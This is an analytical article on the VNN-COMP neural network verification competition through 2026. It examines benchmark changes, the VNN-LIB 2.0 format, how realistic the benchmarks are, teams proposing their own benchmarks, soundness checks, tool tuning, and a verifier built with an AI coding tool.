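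The NN4Sys instances seem to have changed little. α,β-CROWN's total stayed at 194 and nnenum's at 22, even though the published description gained six video networks in 2024 and lost one of them in 2026. The 2023 description may have been out of date.

SobolBox complicates the comparison for 2025. Kaulen and colleagues credit it with 107 proofs on NN4Sys and 54 on ML4ACOPF, where it came second. These answers also rested on sampling. In 2026, SobolBox did not enter NN4Sys, and on ML4ACOPF it received credit for three counterexamples and no proofs.

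The lower cGAN scores in 2026 probably reflect a change in the benchmark rather than worse tools. The organisers list a new version, cgan2026, with the same number of instances. Its description is the same as in 2023, so it is unclear what changed, but nnenum's fall from 17 solved instances to 1 suggests that the change was substantial. In 2024, NeuralSAT lost points for 11 cGAN answers only because, as Brix and colleagues explain, it returned its counterexamples in a slightly different format from the one the organisers expected.

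ML4ACOPF provides the clearest evidence of progress. Part of the jump in solved instances after 2023 comes from a larger version of the benchmark, with 69 instances, which the organisers introduced in 2024. They also reran the 2023 version that year, and α,β-CROWN solved 22 of its 23 instances, up from 19 the year before. On the larger version, it went from solving 62 instances to 68 in two years. More tools can now handle the equations as well. One scored points on the benchmark in 2023, two in 2024, four in 2025 and eight in 2026.

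## How realistic the benchmarks are

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances in the regular track and Vibecheck solved 92%. How well these results predict performance on real systems depends on how closely the benchmarks resemble the networks and requirements that engineers work with. There are good reasons to doubt that the resemblance is close, and several come from the competition's organisers.

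### Changing the network to fit the format

The proposers of cGAN joined two networks into one, and those of ML4ACOPF attached physical equations to theirs, because they had few other options under VNN-LIB 1.0. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that the format can't express many of the properties users want to write. Four of the paper's eleven authors also helped organise the 2026 competition.

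A VNN-LIB 1.0 file can describe properties of only one network and can't refer to the neurons inside it. Even properties that fit the format take up a lot of space. For example, the robustness of an image classifier takes one line to state in mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

Cordeiro and colleagues also point to an "embedding gap" between the numbers a network receives and the objects a user cares about. SafeNLP, the chatbot benchmark, is an example. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies them. The competition includes only the small network. Each input set is a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, so a proof doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

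Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB deals with some of these problems. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to merging networks because the merged file is not the one that runs in practice. Merging also prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between two copies of the same network. In the new version, a property can involve several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values from hidden layers. Users can also specify the number type, such as 32-bit floating point. This matters because verifiers often treat a network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them.

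For example, suppose a network f estimates how many rows a database query matches. The file can declare f twice, mark the second copy as equal to the first, and describe a counterexample directly:

x ≤ x′ and f(x) > f(x′)

The published grammar includes addition, subtraction and multiplication but still has no sine or cosine, so the power-flow equations in ML4ACOPF would have to stay inside the network. It also has no operator for counting how many conditions hold, which Changan needed for its car outlines. Version 2.0 could probably express the tree of small networks that NN4Sys replaced with a single network, as a list of cases for the root network's output.

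So far the new format has had little effect on the main ranking. According to Ladner and colleagues, every regular benchmark in 2026 also came in version 1.0, so none of them needed the new features. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. The organisers have no descriptions of them yet, but the names suggest what each one uses:

| Benchmark | Probable new feature | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN |
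|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, non-linear | Multiplying variables | 34 | 16 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Comparing two networks | 46 | 4 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | Comparing two runs of one network | 0 | 50 |
| Smart turn, multimodal | Several inputs | 0 | 50 |

α,β-CROWN answered all 200 instances, but half of them belong to benchmarks in which every property fails. Those two benchmarks show that tools can read the new files and search for counterexamples. They don't test whether a tool can prove anything about several inputs or two runs at once. The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

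### Easy applications and hard image classifiers

Some of the 2026 results suggest that realistic benchmarks are easier than artificial ones, though this claim appears in none of the competition reports. The most striking results come from SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal verifier. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to reveal differences between modern tools.

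| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 150 | 149 | 150 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 147 | 152 |
| SafeNLP (chatbot sentences) | 1,080 | 823 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 200 | 33 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 200 | 35 | 178 |
| Challenging Certified Training (image classifiers) | 60 | 11 | 38 |

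The malware classification benchmark has an obvious practical use, but it hardly distinguishes the winning tool from one that serves as a teaching example. Seven tools solved the Collins Aerospace benchmark completely, so it has a similar problem. In 2023, Brix and colleagues advised benchmark proposers to avoid tasks that every tool can solve and tasks that none can.

The subject matter doesn't explain the whole difference, though. CORA consists of image classifiers, and SuperSimple came within five instances of the best result. LSNC-ReLU, by contrast, concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone. Its network has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and the next best tool solved nine.

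How the proposers chose the instances matters more. The α,β-CROWN team removed CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images that CROWN, a standard method for computing bounds, could verify. SuperSimple relies on CROWN and an improved version of it, so, as expected, it proved none of the remaining properties. All its correct answers on these two benchmarks were counterexamples.

Kaulen also selected for difficulty when he built Challenging Certified Training, which uses six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and it settled 95% of them. For the benchmark, he took ten properties per network, including three that had timed out, so unsolved cases made up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original set. A developer checking ordinary images on these networks would have a much easier time than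 the competition score of 38 out of 60 suggests.

There is still a good case for keeping image classifiers. Kaulen argues that better robustness training has limited practical value if nobody can verify the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time. On the worst of his six networks, 14% of the properties timed out. Many verifiers also support local robustness, and many networks for this task are publicly available, which makes comparisons easier.

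Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University propose a different remedy for easy benchmarks. Their program, Relusplitter, rewrites the network in an existing instance so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It targets "stable" ReLU units, which a verifier doesn't need to split because their input is always positive or always negative over the allowed input set.

Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 2 and 6. One way to make the problem harder is to replace ReLU(z) with

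ReLU(ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z) + 4)

The result is the same for every z, but both inner units now switch between zero and a positive value at z = 4, so a verifier may have to split them.

The 2026 Relusplitter benchmark mixes original and rewritten instances from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. The benchmark therefore distinguishes between mid-ranked tools but not between the top two. Rewriting the networks also makes them less realistic, since an engineer would have no reason to deploy the rewritten versions.

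### Competing on your own benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026: NN4Sys, ViT, LSNC-ReLU, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, Yolo and SoundnessBench. These account for 29% of the available points. Other competing teams also proposed benchmarks, but fewer. At least 13 of the 24 benchmarks have a proposer who also entered a tool that year.

The competition reports don't describe this as a conflict of interest, but a team benefits from proposing and voting for problems that suit its own methods. König (2025) makes a related criticism of the wider literature in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University. According to the thesis, researchers typically evaluate a verifier on a few benchmarks, often ones created solely to test it. ViT partly fits this description, because the α,β-CROWN team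 developed the benchmark from its own research on networks with operations other than ReLU.

As safeguards, the organisers run tools on new random instances and publish the results and scoring scripts. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 teams had to finalise their settings before the final test sets became public. Equal weighting of benchmarks prevents a team from gaining an advantage by submitting thousands of instances.

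These measures have limits. The random instances still come from networks the proposers know well and may have studied for months before anyone else. Equal weighting limits the influence of each benchmark, but it doesn't limit how many benchmarks one team can propose. The organisers also have ties to competing teams. Six of the 2026 report's nine authors belong to teams with a tool in the competition, though none of the six belongs to the winning team.

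Grouping the published scores by proposer gives a rough test of whether the α,β-CROWN team benefited from its own benchmarks:

| Tool | Score on the team's 7 benchmarks (maximum 700) | Score on the other 17 (maximum 1,700) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 644 | 1,700 |
| Vibecheck | 646 | 1,633 |
| PyRAT | 381 | 1,433 |
| NeuralSAT | 353 | 1,373 |

α,β-CROWN had a perfect score on every benchmark that someone else proposed, and Vibecheck narrowly beat it on the seven it proposed itself. It would have won without them. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, however, did much worse on those seven than on the rest. The seven may simply be harder. They may also favour fast bound computation and splitting on a graphics processor, which both leading tools use. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

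### When nobody knows the right answer

In 2026, ACT reported 77 more proofs than α,β-CROWN on ViT, the vision-transformer benchmark. Ladner and colleagues do not explain why. ACT's result set the maximum score for the benchmark, so α,β-CROWN received only 61.5 points.

ACT's results on the distribution-shift benchmark give some reason for caution. Eight of the benchmark's 72 properties fail, and ACT found a counterexample for one and gave wrong answers on the other seven. The published results don't show whether those answers were false proofs or invalid counterexamples. ACT's answers on ViT couldn't be checked this way because nearly all known counterexamples had been filtered out.

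Other benchmarks have the same weakness. No tool received credit for a counterexample on NN4Sys, VGGNet16, ViT or Yolo in 2026, so a program that printed "holds" for every instance would have scored 100 on each of them. Brix and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and suggested making a certain share of every benchmark's properties false. The α,β-CROWN team kept some false properties in CIFAR-100 to avoid this problem.

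Two synthetic benchmarks address the problem more directly. The α,β-CROWN team built **SoundnessBench** around counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so a tool that mistakes a failed attack for a proof will give wrong answers. The counterexamples do seem hard to find, since SuperSimple's attack found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7.

α,β-CROWN also gave one wrong answer on its own benchmark. It had solved 59 of the 60 instances, compared with Vibecheck's 53, but the penalty put it in second place. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and scored zero.

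**SAT ReLU**, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, uses logic puzzles with known answers. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause can become a single unit:

ReLU(b − a − c)

The unit outputs 1 if a and c are false and b is true, which is the only case that makes the clause false. Otherwise it outputs 0. Subtracting all such units from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Further units reject inputs between 0 and 1. A "counterexample" is then an assignment that satisfies every clause, and a proof shows that no such assignment exists.

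Half of the 100 puzzles have a solution. Four tools answered all of them correctly in 2026, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA one.

A good result on these benchmarks is useful evidence, but it may not carry over to other kinds of network. SAT ReLU uses networks with one hidden layer. The competition's version of SoundnessBench has no transformer, although Marabou's false proofs in 2023 came from a fault that affected vision transformers. ACT did not enter SoundnessBench, and its error-free results on SAT ReLU consist of 50 counterexamples and only one proof.

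Rounding causes another problem. On the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which covers all 50 instances, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. So on at least one instance, tools earned points for opposite answers, probably because the rules accept a counterexample within a small tolerance but don't use it to mark another tool wrong.

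In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce a proof that another program can check. This would settle cases like ViT without relying on a competing verifier to find a counterexample.

### The work of supporting every benchmark

Brix and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the growing variety of benchmarks "might be daunting for new teams". In 2022, 18 tools registered but only 11 took part. The ranking also favours tools that support every benchmark, because a tool can lose up to 100 points for each one it can't handle.

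Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 and did at least as well as Vanderbilt's NNV on every one. NNV still finished fifth, ahead of Bright in seventh, because it scored points on eight more benchmarks. Bright might be the better choice for a user with an ordinary ReLU network, even though it ranks lower overall.

The second concern is that the rules allow teams to tune their tools for each benchmark. Many successful tools combine several methods, each with its own settings, and Brix and colleagues note that users may struggle to find good settings for a new problem without detailed knowledge of the tool. VNN-COMP (2026) requires teams that publish a paper on their tool to state how they configured it, but these papers are optional.

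König tested what happens without tuning. He ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per problem. The main experiments with ReLU networks gave these results for the three tools that use graphics processors:

| Tool | MNIST, solved out of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, solved out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
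| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |

α,β-CROWN had won the competition in both 2021 and 2022, but with default settings it came well behind BaDNB on CIFAR-10. König also calculated each tool's *marginal contribution*, the number of solved problems that would be lost if that tool were removed from the group. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST this was zero. It solved the most problems, but at least one of the other two could solve each of them.

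König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another, which a ranking by total score hides. He also says the 2022 competition used a larger and more varied set of networks than most earlier studies. His experiments cover only local robustness and use older versions of the tools, so they don't show how the 2026 versions would perform without tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, and it came fourth in 2026.

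Vibecheck is the best evidence that supporting every benchmark has become less of a burden. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines several established techniques with a splitting method that they describe as "maybe new". It entered every benchmark, reached 97% of the winner's score and had no wrong answers in the regular track. The same group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh.

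Wehbe and Bak were experienced, however. Bak's group has entered the competition since 2020, and VNN-COMP lists him as one of its two general chairs. He knew the benchmarks, the rules and the methods that had worked before. Vibecheck shows that an experienced team can now write the necessary code quickly. It is still unclear whether a team new to verification could do the same, although participation rose from eight teams in 2025 to eleven in 2026.
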